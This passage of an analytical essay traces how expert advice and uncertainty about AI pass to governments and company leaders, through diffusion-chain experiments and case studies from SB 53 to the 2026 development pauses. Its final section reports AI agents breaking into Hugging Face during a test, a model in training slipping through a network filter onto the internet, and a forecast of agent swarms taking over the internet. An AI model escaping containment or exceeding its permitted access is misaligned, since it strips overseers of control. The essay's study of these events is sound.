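DeGroot's model makes people more naive than they often are. The staffer treats expert A's estimate as new information in every round, although A has learned nothing new and part of A's estimate now comes from the staffer himself. A careful staffer would ask A what had changed since last time. In an information cascade, by contrast, people reason correctly but see only one another's choices. Real people would also change the weights if one expert turned out to be wrong. Still, the experiments on the weight of advice found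 that people do something like this averaging when they hear a view once. Few keep track of where each part of their opinion came from.

### What goes missing on the way

Real people pass on summaries rather than the exact numbers that people share in DeGroot's model, and a summary usually leaves out most of the evidence and much of the doubt. March and Simon named this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and then passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

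Suppose an engineer reports that an AI model broke into three of ten test systems, but that the testers had given it a hint in two of those three. The head of the team writes that the model can sometimes break into systems with help. A staffer then writes in the minister's briefing that the model can break into protected systems. Each summary seemed reasonable, but the minister doesn't know about the hints. She can't check the conclusion against the evidence, so she can only decide how far to trust the staffer.

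March and Simon saw that whoever summarises the facts gains power, because everyone further along has to work from that person's reading of them.

When people pass on a view, they lose much more of the information about its reliability than of its conclusion. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, played people one-minute economic forecasts and paid them to pass on the content faithfully in a voice message. The forecasts differed in what they predicted and in how reliable they sounded. Other people then heard either an original forecast or a retelling. Retelling weakened the effect of a forecast's prediction on what listeners thought it predicted by about 34%, and the effect of its apparent reliability on how reliable they thought it was by 91%. People who heard the originals changed their beliefs about the economy twice as much after a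 reliable-sounding forecast as after an unreliable-sounding one, but people who heard retellings changed their beliefs about equally after both.

This can lead to bad decisions even if the conclusion is passed on accurately. Suppose half of all reports to a minister come from thorough tests, which give the right answer 90% of the time, and half from quick ones, which do so 60% of the time. If she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the capability exists, she should move to 79% after a "yes" from a thorough test and to 39% after a "yes" from a quick one. If nobody tells her which kind of test it was, she should move to 56% after a "yes" from either. If her threshold for requiring the tests is 67%, she would never require them, even when a thorough test had found the capability.

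When asked, the people in the experiment could say how reliable the forecast was, and they considered its reliability as important as the prediction. But it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder on the screen to mention both, the difference between the two kinds of loss disappeared. Including a percentage for confidence in the forecasts was not enough, as they found much the same pattern. Putting the question "How sure are we, and why?" in every briefing may work better than telling staff that uncertainty matters, which they already know.

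The participants were passing on spoken messages about subjects outside their jobs, whereas a civil servant can attach the original report. But written summaries have the same weakness. Graeber and colleagues cite a review by the research organisation RAND, which examined the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The review found that the executive summary omitted several of the full report's qualifications, and that people treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

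Longer chains can also change the overall message. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied this using triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person. The second talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people.

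In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Later people in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and environmental damage in another, although the first person in each chain had read the same articles.

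The impression that triclosan was dangerous lasted better. Negative statements disappeared more slowly than positive ones, so they made up a growing share of what people heard. People also tended to keep the statements that fit their own view of the danger and drop those that didn't, though this tendency was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25). Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their initial view towards the message they heard, which is similar to the weights in the advice experiments.

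Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains using a rule based on these results. In most cases, people's small initial leaning grew as the message moved along, even if the original message was neutral or pointed the other way. DeGroot's averaging can't produce this growth, because an average always lies between the highest and lowest views in it. Views in the simulation became more extreme because people altered the message as well as their own views. By the end, the message mostly reflected what the people in the chain had believed beforehand.

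The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a ministry. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan, they worked from memory, and they received the same 15 euros however well they passed on the information. Participants who worried about chemicals made the message more alarming, but officials who expect a new technology to be harmless might make it more reassuring.

### Why a borrowed conclusion is hard to correct

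Someone who knows only that an adviser said "yes" can't tell whether new evidence undermines that answer, as with the minister who heard that the company had restricted the model's tools. In an organisation, any correction also has to pass through the same people who left out the details the first time.

Even a correction that reaches everyone may not remove the whole error. Suppose that after all four people in the earlier network have settled at 61%, expert A discovers that the test behind the original 80% was faulty, and drops to 20%. If everyone keeps averaging as before, they will eventually settle at 34%, whereas they would have settled at 21% if A had said 20% from the beginning. The faulty test still affects the result because it has already raised the estimates of the staffer and expert B, which then pull A's estimate back up. A minister who considered the harm four times as bad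 as the delay would have a threshold of 25%, so she would keep requiring tests because of a result that A had withdrawn.

The four could avoid this by recording their reasons. A note such as "61%, mostly because of A's test" would let the staffer start again from his original estimate and take A's new one into account. Without it, he has only his current number and can't work out how much of it came from the test.

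Showing people the original evidence again may not be enough either. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) had 14 chains of eight people pass along messages about nuclear energy or food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together contained equal numbers of positive and negative statements. At the sixth position the chain split in two, with one person seeing only the fifth person's message and another also seeing the original articles.

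People who saw the articles were more accurate, distorting 20% of statements compared with 61% for those who saw only the message. But on nuclear energy, their messages were still more negative than those of the people who started the chains, and not significantly less negative than those of people who hadn't seen the articles. There were only seven chains on each topic, so the experiment may have missed a small reduction in slant. Also, nobody told the participants that the message they had received was slanted. An official correcting a briefing can say which claim was wrong and which conclusions depended on it, and that may work better than sending round the original report.

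## How have arguments about AI reached governments?

In the experiments with mayors and legislators, researchers decided which officials heard which information. When a government makes a real decision about AI, the public can often find out who advised it, but seldom whether it would have acted differently without the advice. A decision that matches an adviser's recommendation is weak evidence of influence if the government was likely to make it anyway.

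### California's expert report

In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. The bill would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the tech industry had lobbied intensely against it (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Newsom gave a technical reason in his veto message, which The Hill quoted. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

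Newsom then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Newsom wanted a scientific analysis of the most capable models' abilities and risks. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released its final report in June. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the report's principles as a guide to "evidence-based" laws that balance safety with innovation.

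Li had already argued against SB 1047 in a *Fortune* article in August 2024, so Newsom knew that at least one of his three experts was wary of strict rules. Her opposition may have made the group's support for new rules more persuasive to others who had opposed the bill.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53. The table compares it with the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

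| What the report advised | What SB 53 does |
| --- | --- |
| Companies should disclose more about how they manage risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
| The state should collect reports of harmful incidents | Companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks |
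| Outsiders should be able to check companies' claims | It requires no independent audit, though companies must say how they use outside evaluators |
| Rules should keep up with the technology | A state department recommends updates every year |

The law follows the report closely on everything except outside checks. Most of what it requires concerns transparency, and it does much less about verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were a little more guarded, saying in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report.

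Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* notes that State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the draft report came out. He said then that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work. The February version covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents in July, after the final report, and his office said he had based them on its recommendations. So the report probably shaped the text of the law. But Wiener had wanted stricter rules all along and didn't need experts to convince him that AI was risky. He mainly learned from the report what kind of bill Newsom would find hard to veto.

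It is harder to say why Newsom signed. The report may have persuaded him, or he may have deferred to it. The title of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests another explanation, that the bill suited the industry. SB 1047 would have forced companies to test their models, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they already do, which costs them far less. Newsom's objection to the first bill also applies to the second, because SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers of the most capable models and would miss small, specialised models. Either he had changed his mind about that objection or it had never been decisive.

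To show that Newsom deferred to the experts, we would need a case where he followed a recommendation he disliked. The closest thing to a recommendation he disliked was outside checking of companies' claims, which is the area where the law does least.

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Newsom's advisers published their reasons, but in Washington much of the advice came from people who worked inside the offices they advised, and the public saw little of what they said.

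In October 2023 the news organisation Politico criticised a network of AI advisers whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The foundation was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with majority leader Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI companies and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

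Politico's article said the fellows belonged to a network that was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain tech companies. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an account of the Politico article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports a different objection from the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who later contributed to the California report. She argued that licences would entrench the firms that Open Philanthropy was connected to.

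The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships, denies having an agenda. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports Horizon's statement that it doesn't take policy positions and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization." Horizon also says that it doesn't screen applicants for their views. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon argues that policymakers were too slow to understand earlier technologies such as social media and need staff who know the subject. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

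Levine's answer is fair but incomplete. Horizon began as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, which gave it $2.9 million to get started. Open Philanthropy had announced the first class of 15 fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity, as part of "our Technology Policy Fellowship". A funder can affect what fellows believe without choosing them individually, by choosing an organisation that recruits from a community it already agrees with. However, a source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and the Examiner reported that some had published essays against the most apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

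It is mostly unknown whether any fellow changed a decision. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to put American buyers of such chips ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. But many Republicans who had never met a Horizon fellow also wanted to keep chips from China, and offices already interested in a subject are more likely to ask for someone who knows about it. If more offices wanted fellows than Horizon could supply, it could place them by lottery, and researchers could compare the offices that got a fellow with those that didn't, much as Zelizer did with briefings. Congress never passed the licensing plan,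 so having fellows in the right offices was not enough to get it through.

There is better evidence about RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed the order, repeated the charge in a letter in which he also accused RAND of helping to censor Americans. According to the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that required companies to report on their training and safety tests. Shortly before Biden signed the order, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told staff that their analyses had informed it. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's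 *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) includes another reply from RAND, which describes its job as researching important questions and sharing the results.

So RAND agrees that it contributed but disputes how much. Cruz's best evidence is that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks earlier. This match doesn't prove that RAND shaped the order, because RAND was in touch with the White House and its official may have recommended things that he knew or guessed were coming. Other advisers may also have been suggesting the same measures. Suppose we start with 50% confidence that RAND changed what was in the order. The chance of all six recommendations appearing might be 90% if it did and perhaps 50% if it didn't. The match should then raise our confidence only to 64%. The reported drafts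 are stronger evidence than the match, and comparing them with the final text would be better still.

In this case we can also see who trusted whom. Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip export controls. After Matheny moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million to spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* says that the foundation had been impressed by his earlier work, including at CSET and in the White House. CSET, RAND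 and Horizon shared a funder, and Matheny had led the first two and advised the third. An official who heard the same view from CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow might have mistaken it for independent agreement.

Critics see a conflict of interest because Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which supported export controls. (In 2025 he transferred his stake to his charity.) Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The federal government also reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so taxpayers ultimately paid him. The Examiner concedes that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often fund people who already agree with them. That seems right, but the problem of counting the same view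 three times remains.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz asked several federal agencies whether they had used staff paid by outside groups to complete the work that Biden's order required, because the agencies had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. The answer soon became less important, because Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it.

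### Cryptographic weaknesses that almost nobody could examine

The officials who read RAND's drafts could ask other specialists about them, but in December 2026 most governments had to respond to a technical claim without seeing any of the reasoning behind it.

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that tests of unreleased AI models had led each of them, working separately, to mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws don't affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The companies had told the US government first. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they didn't name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

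By then, governments had already acted. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, The Record, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't say which algorithms it affected and referred questions about its origin to the NSA (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office then said that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment (The News International,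 *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

A minister in another country could find two companies, three American agencies, a British agency and a prime minister's office all saying much the same thing, but it is unclear whether Britain's agreement counts as a second opinion. The prime minister's office presumably relied on the NCSC, which learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't say whether British mathematicians had checked the discovery themselves.

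The two separate discoveries are stronger evidence, but outsiders have only the companies' word that they were separate. The NSA has less to gain than the companies from exaggerating the discoveries, and because it breaks codes, it has some reason to keep useful weaknesses secret. Its public call to replace the affected systems is therefore better evidence than the companies' statement alone.

In this case governments could also act sensibly on fairly little trust, because they had already been planning for years to move to post-quantum encryption to protect against quantum computers. In June 2026 Trump had signed an order that required organisations to move their most important systems by 2030 and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The discoveries only affected how fast to move, and advice on that differed. The NSA wanted its operators to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought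 their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its target of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse warned that nobody should treat the deadline as optional. These responses don't necessarily conflict, because the NSA was mainly addressing the operators of classified and military networks, while the NCSC's timetable covers British organisations in general.

Secrecy caused more trouble for everyone else. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies, but didn't say whether anyone had weakened them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares soared. By the Saturday, a US official was assuring the public that people didn't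 need to hoard food. Specialists who would normally have corrected exaggerated fears couldn't do so with any confidence, because they didn't have the secret methods and were in the same position as anyone else.

That same week, a public case went differently because experts could read the argument. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers reporting new results that one of its models had found about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. It had shared the papers two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. One paper described a quantum attack on some lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. A computer had checked the proofs.

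Rumours had been spreading for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older and very widely used form of encryption, but the panel could say exactly what the results meant. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack shows that the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if engineers scaled them up in a certain way. At the sizes now in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already impractical. The panel put the figure at far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

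CIRG also expected researchers to improve the attack, but didn't know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. So it advised organisations to continue the move, use the highest security level they could, and combine systems based on different mathematics so that one discovery couldn't defeat them all. An official who accepted this advice would still be deferring. But any cryptographer who thought the panel was wrong could read the papers and say why, and the official would probably hear about it.

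Withholding the other methods may well have been right, since publishing a working attack would help criminals and hostile states. The US government could still provide some of the benefits of review by showing the methods to outside cryptographers with security clearances and letting them announce whether they agree, how they checked and what they remain unsure about. None of the public statements says whether anyone has done this.

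### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

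The evidence doesn't identify who or what changed Trump's mind. Among his advisers, Clayton seems the obvious candidate. He is a lawyer who used to run the US financial markets regulator, so he would have to rely on advisers of his own for the technical questions. There is no public record of who told Clayton about the risks, or of what he told Trump. Creating the task force was part of the change, so its advice can't explain why Trump created it.

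The cryptographic discoveries are another possibility. Anthropic and OpenAI said they made them "in recent months" and promptly told the government, so Trump could have heard about them before October. But the companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't check whether the discoveries came too late to matter.

Other explanations don't involve technical advice. AI was a newly prominent issue in the November midterm elections, and Trump was discussing it with President Xi Jinping of China that autumn. The change may also be smaller than it looks. A person can believe that AI won't destroy humanity and still want guardrails against lesser harms, and Trump had softened his language more than his policy. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United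 States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

### Do governments listen to official expert bodies?

Several governments have tried to make expert advice less dependent on who happens to know the leader. The most ambitious attempt is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, largely leaving the choice of aims to governments. It also describes where experts disagree. For example, it said that some experts considered it implausible that people could lose control of AI, while others considered it likely.

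A leader who reads the report learns the range of opinion, which summaries usually leave out, as well as a conclusion. But the report recommends nothing, so it is hard to connect to any decision, and the clearest early evidence of its influence is discouraging. The first edition appeared in time for a summit in Paris in February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Their refusals do not show that they rejected the report's evidence, but there is little sign that it affected what either government did there.

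The UK AI Security Institute employs technical staff who test AI models, often before companies release them, and it gives ministers advice that doesn't depend entirely on those companies. It can't block a release, and it needs the companies' cooperation to get early access. The best evidence that anyone acts on its findings comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found, and said they had fixed them. A company can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but a minister who hears that a model is dangerous usually has to take the institute's word for it. There is much less public evidence about how often ministers have changed a decision because of the institute's advice.

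The United States has given expert agencies more formal power. According to a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), an executive order gives federal agencies the job of deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", so specialists make part of the decision instead of only advising on it. The order also lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. Open findings help the whole research community, according to the letter. If the director shares few of the assessments, other officials will often have a conclusion from the NSA and no outside expert able to check it, as they did that December.

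California may provide a better test of whether legislators act on expert advice. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law every year. Anyone will be able to see which recommendations legislators adopt, and whether those include any that the tech industry opposes.

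## How have technical arguments shaped decisions in AI companies?

Companies rarely publish the advice they receive, while governments publish at least some of theirs. Two of the best records of who convinced whom inside the AI industry became public only because of lawsuits.

### Kevin Scott's email

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. The following month Microsoft announced it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the email later became public, heavily redacted, in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

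In Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), the court's copy of their exchange, Scott says he was wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI and Google's AI labs while they were competing to build the most impressive game-playing system. The labs later used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When Scott looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models, he became "very, very worried".

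Scott's main evidence was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Microsoft already had the design, but training a copy took about six months because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had built the model at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott could already see the effects in Google's products. A measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

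Nadella replied the same day. He called it a "very good email" that explained why he wanted "to do this", and he copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer.

Nadella knew more than most non-experts, having trained as an engineer and run Microsoft's search and cloud businesses. He could have checked the six-month figure by asking the team that trained the copy. Scott's inferences from it, that Microsoft was years behind and that catching up was worth a great deal of money, were much harder to check, so Nadella had to trust him to some extent. Scott's admission that he had misjudged the competition made him more believable, since executives don't usually volunteer such mistakes to their boss. But Scott was also the technology chief, and saying the infrastructure was inadequate might get him a bigger budget for it.

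The email is better evidence of Nadella's reasons than of what changed his mind, because his reply suggests he already wanted the deal. The evidence in the unredacted parts also mostly concerns Google's lead, which was a reason to get help but not to choose OpenAI. Scott may have argued for OpenAI in the redacted parts or in an earlier message, since his email was itself a reply.

The email may have mattered more to Hood. Nadella sent her all of it instead of just telling her that Scott was worried. This avoided what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. Hood could see that much of the case rested on one slow training project and ask about it.

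### The case against Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had written a memo making a case against him. On 1 October 2025 Sutskever answered questions about the memo under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that some of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo concerned tension between Altman and Jason Kwon, another executive, over the new model GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever had received all of those screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and had never spoken to Kwon about them. His memo suggested that the board might want to talk to certain people, such as the executives Bob McGrew and Peter Welinder.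 He testified that he didn't know whether anyone had, and that he hadn't discussed it with the other directors.

When a lawyer asked whether it had been a mistake to rely on second-hand knowledge, Sutskever said that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". Later in the deposition, he testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

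Screenshots make second-hand knowledge easy to mistake for first-hand knowledge. The reader sees the original words, which is better than a summary, but only in the messages someone else chose to show. As with the minister's second adviser, independent confirmation from one of the people Sutskever named would have made the case much stronger, while a contradiction from someone as reliable as Murati would have cancelled out her evidence. But asking them would have been risky, because they all worked for Altman and any of them might have warned him.

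Murati stood by her criticisms in video testimony shown at the trial in 2026, saying that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony makes it less likely that Sutskever misrepresented her, but it doesn't add a second source for her claims. Sutskever also testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the removal, so he wasn't just repeating what Murati told him. The other directors had their own reasons. Helen Toner, another director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

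Many people assumed that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 because of an argument about dangerous AI. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about the safety of the company's products. The directors therefore could have checked most of the accusations without technical training, by asking more people.

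The board then asked OpenAI's staff to accept its conclusion but gave them hardly any of its reasons. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including both Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Altman was back in charge within five days.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2019 Scott worried that his company was moving too slowly, but by 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that the whole industry might be moving too fast. That July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical"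 threshold in the company's safety rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic both later stopped some of their most important work. The table draws on OpenAI's incident report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), and on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
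| --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model, the stage in which it learns from vast amounts of data |
| Stated reason | A model in training had reached the internet | To improve security and alignment; no incident had occurred |
| When work could resume | After OpenAI had confirmed the fix and tested the system further | After at least six weeks |
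| Who decided | "We" | "We" |

OpenAI's model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that its safety case, its evidence-based argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Because someone had written these assumptions down, the company could tell which conclusion no longer held. OpenAI's leaders also needed little technical judgement to see that the model had gone online when it wasn't supposed to.

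OpenAI first stopped only the affected training run and later extended the pause to its other top models, a decision that took more judgement. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, while lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already told staff at a meeting about the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Technical evidence, public pressure, unhappy staff and perhaps a shortage of chips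 all favoured a pause, and nothing OpenAI has published shows how much each contributed.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that the company was still working towards. So the safety case that failed was probably less rigorous than the term suggests.

The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new arrangements. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before its release. These are improvements, but the speed of the system matters less than who may order a stop and how worried they must be before they do.

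In a policy statement, OpenAI cited a call for "extreme caution" by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This makes it plausible that he supported the pause, but it doesn't show that he argued for it or that anyone deferred to him.

Amodei's reasoning is easier to trace, because he explained what had changed his mind in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident.

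Amodei is a former AI researcher, and for the first concern he could look at what was happening inside his own company. The second involved a rival's agents, so he had to rely on other people, and he cited an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He then went well beyond the facts of the incident and predicted that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That forecast was his own judgement, and it is the part non-expert readers would most need help assessing.

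Less is known about the November delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He didn't say in the announcement who had proposed the standard, what it was or how far the company fell short of it. If an Anthropic researcher changed Amodei's mind, the public doesn't know who it was or what they found.

Outsiders also wondered whether the delay was real. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably blow the whistle. Outside evaluators would be a better check. Anthropic has begun to work with some who have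 roughly the same access as employees, and they could report whether the delay happened and what the company did with the time.

A real delay could still make little difference. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland expected this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Lifland's group wants all such research to pause as soon as possible, so it is inclined to find these measures inadequate, but it credited Anthropic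 for the waiting period.

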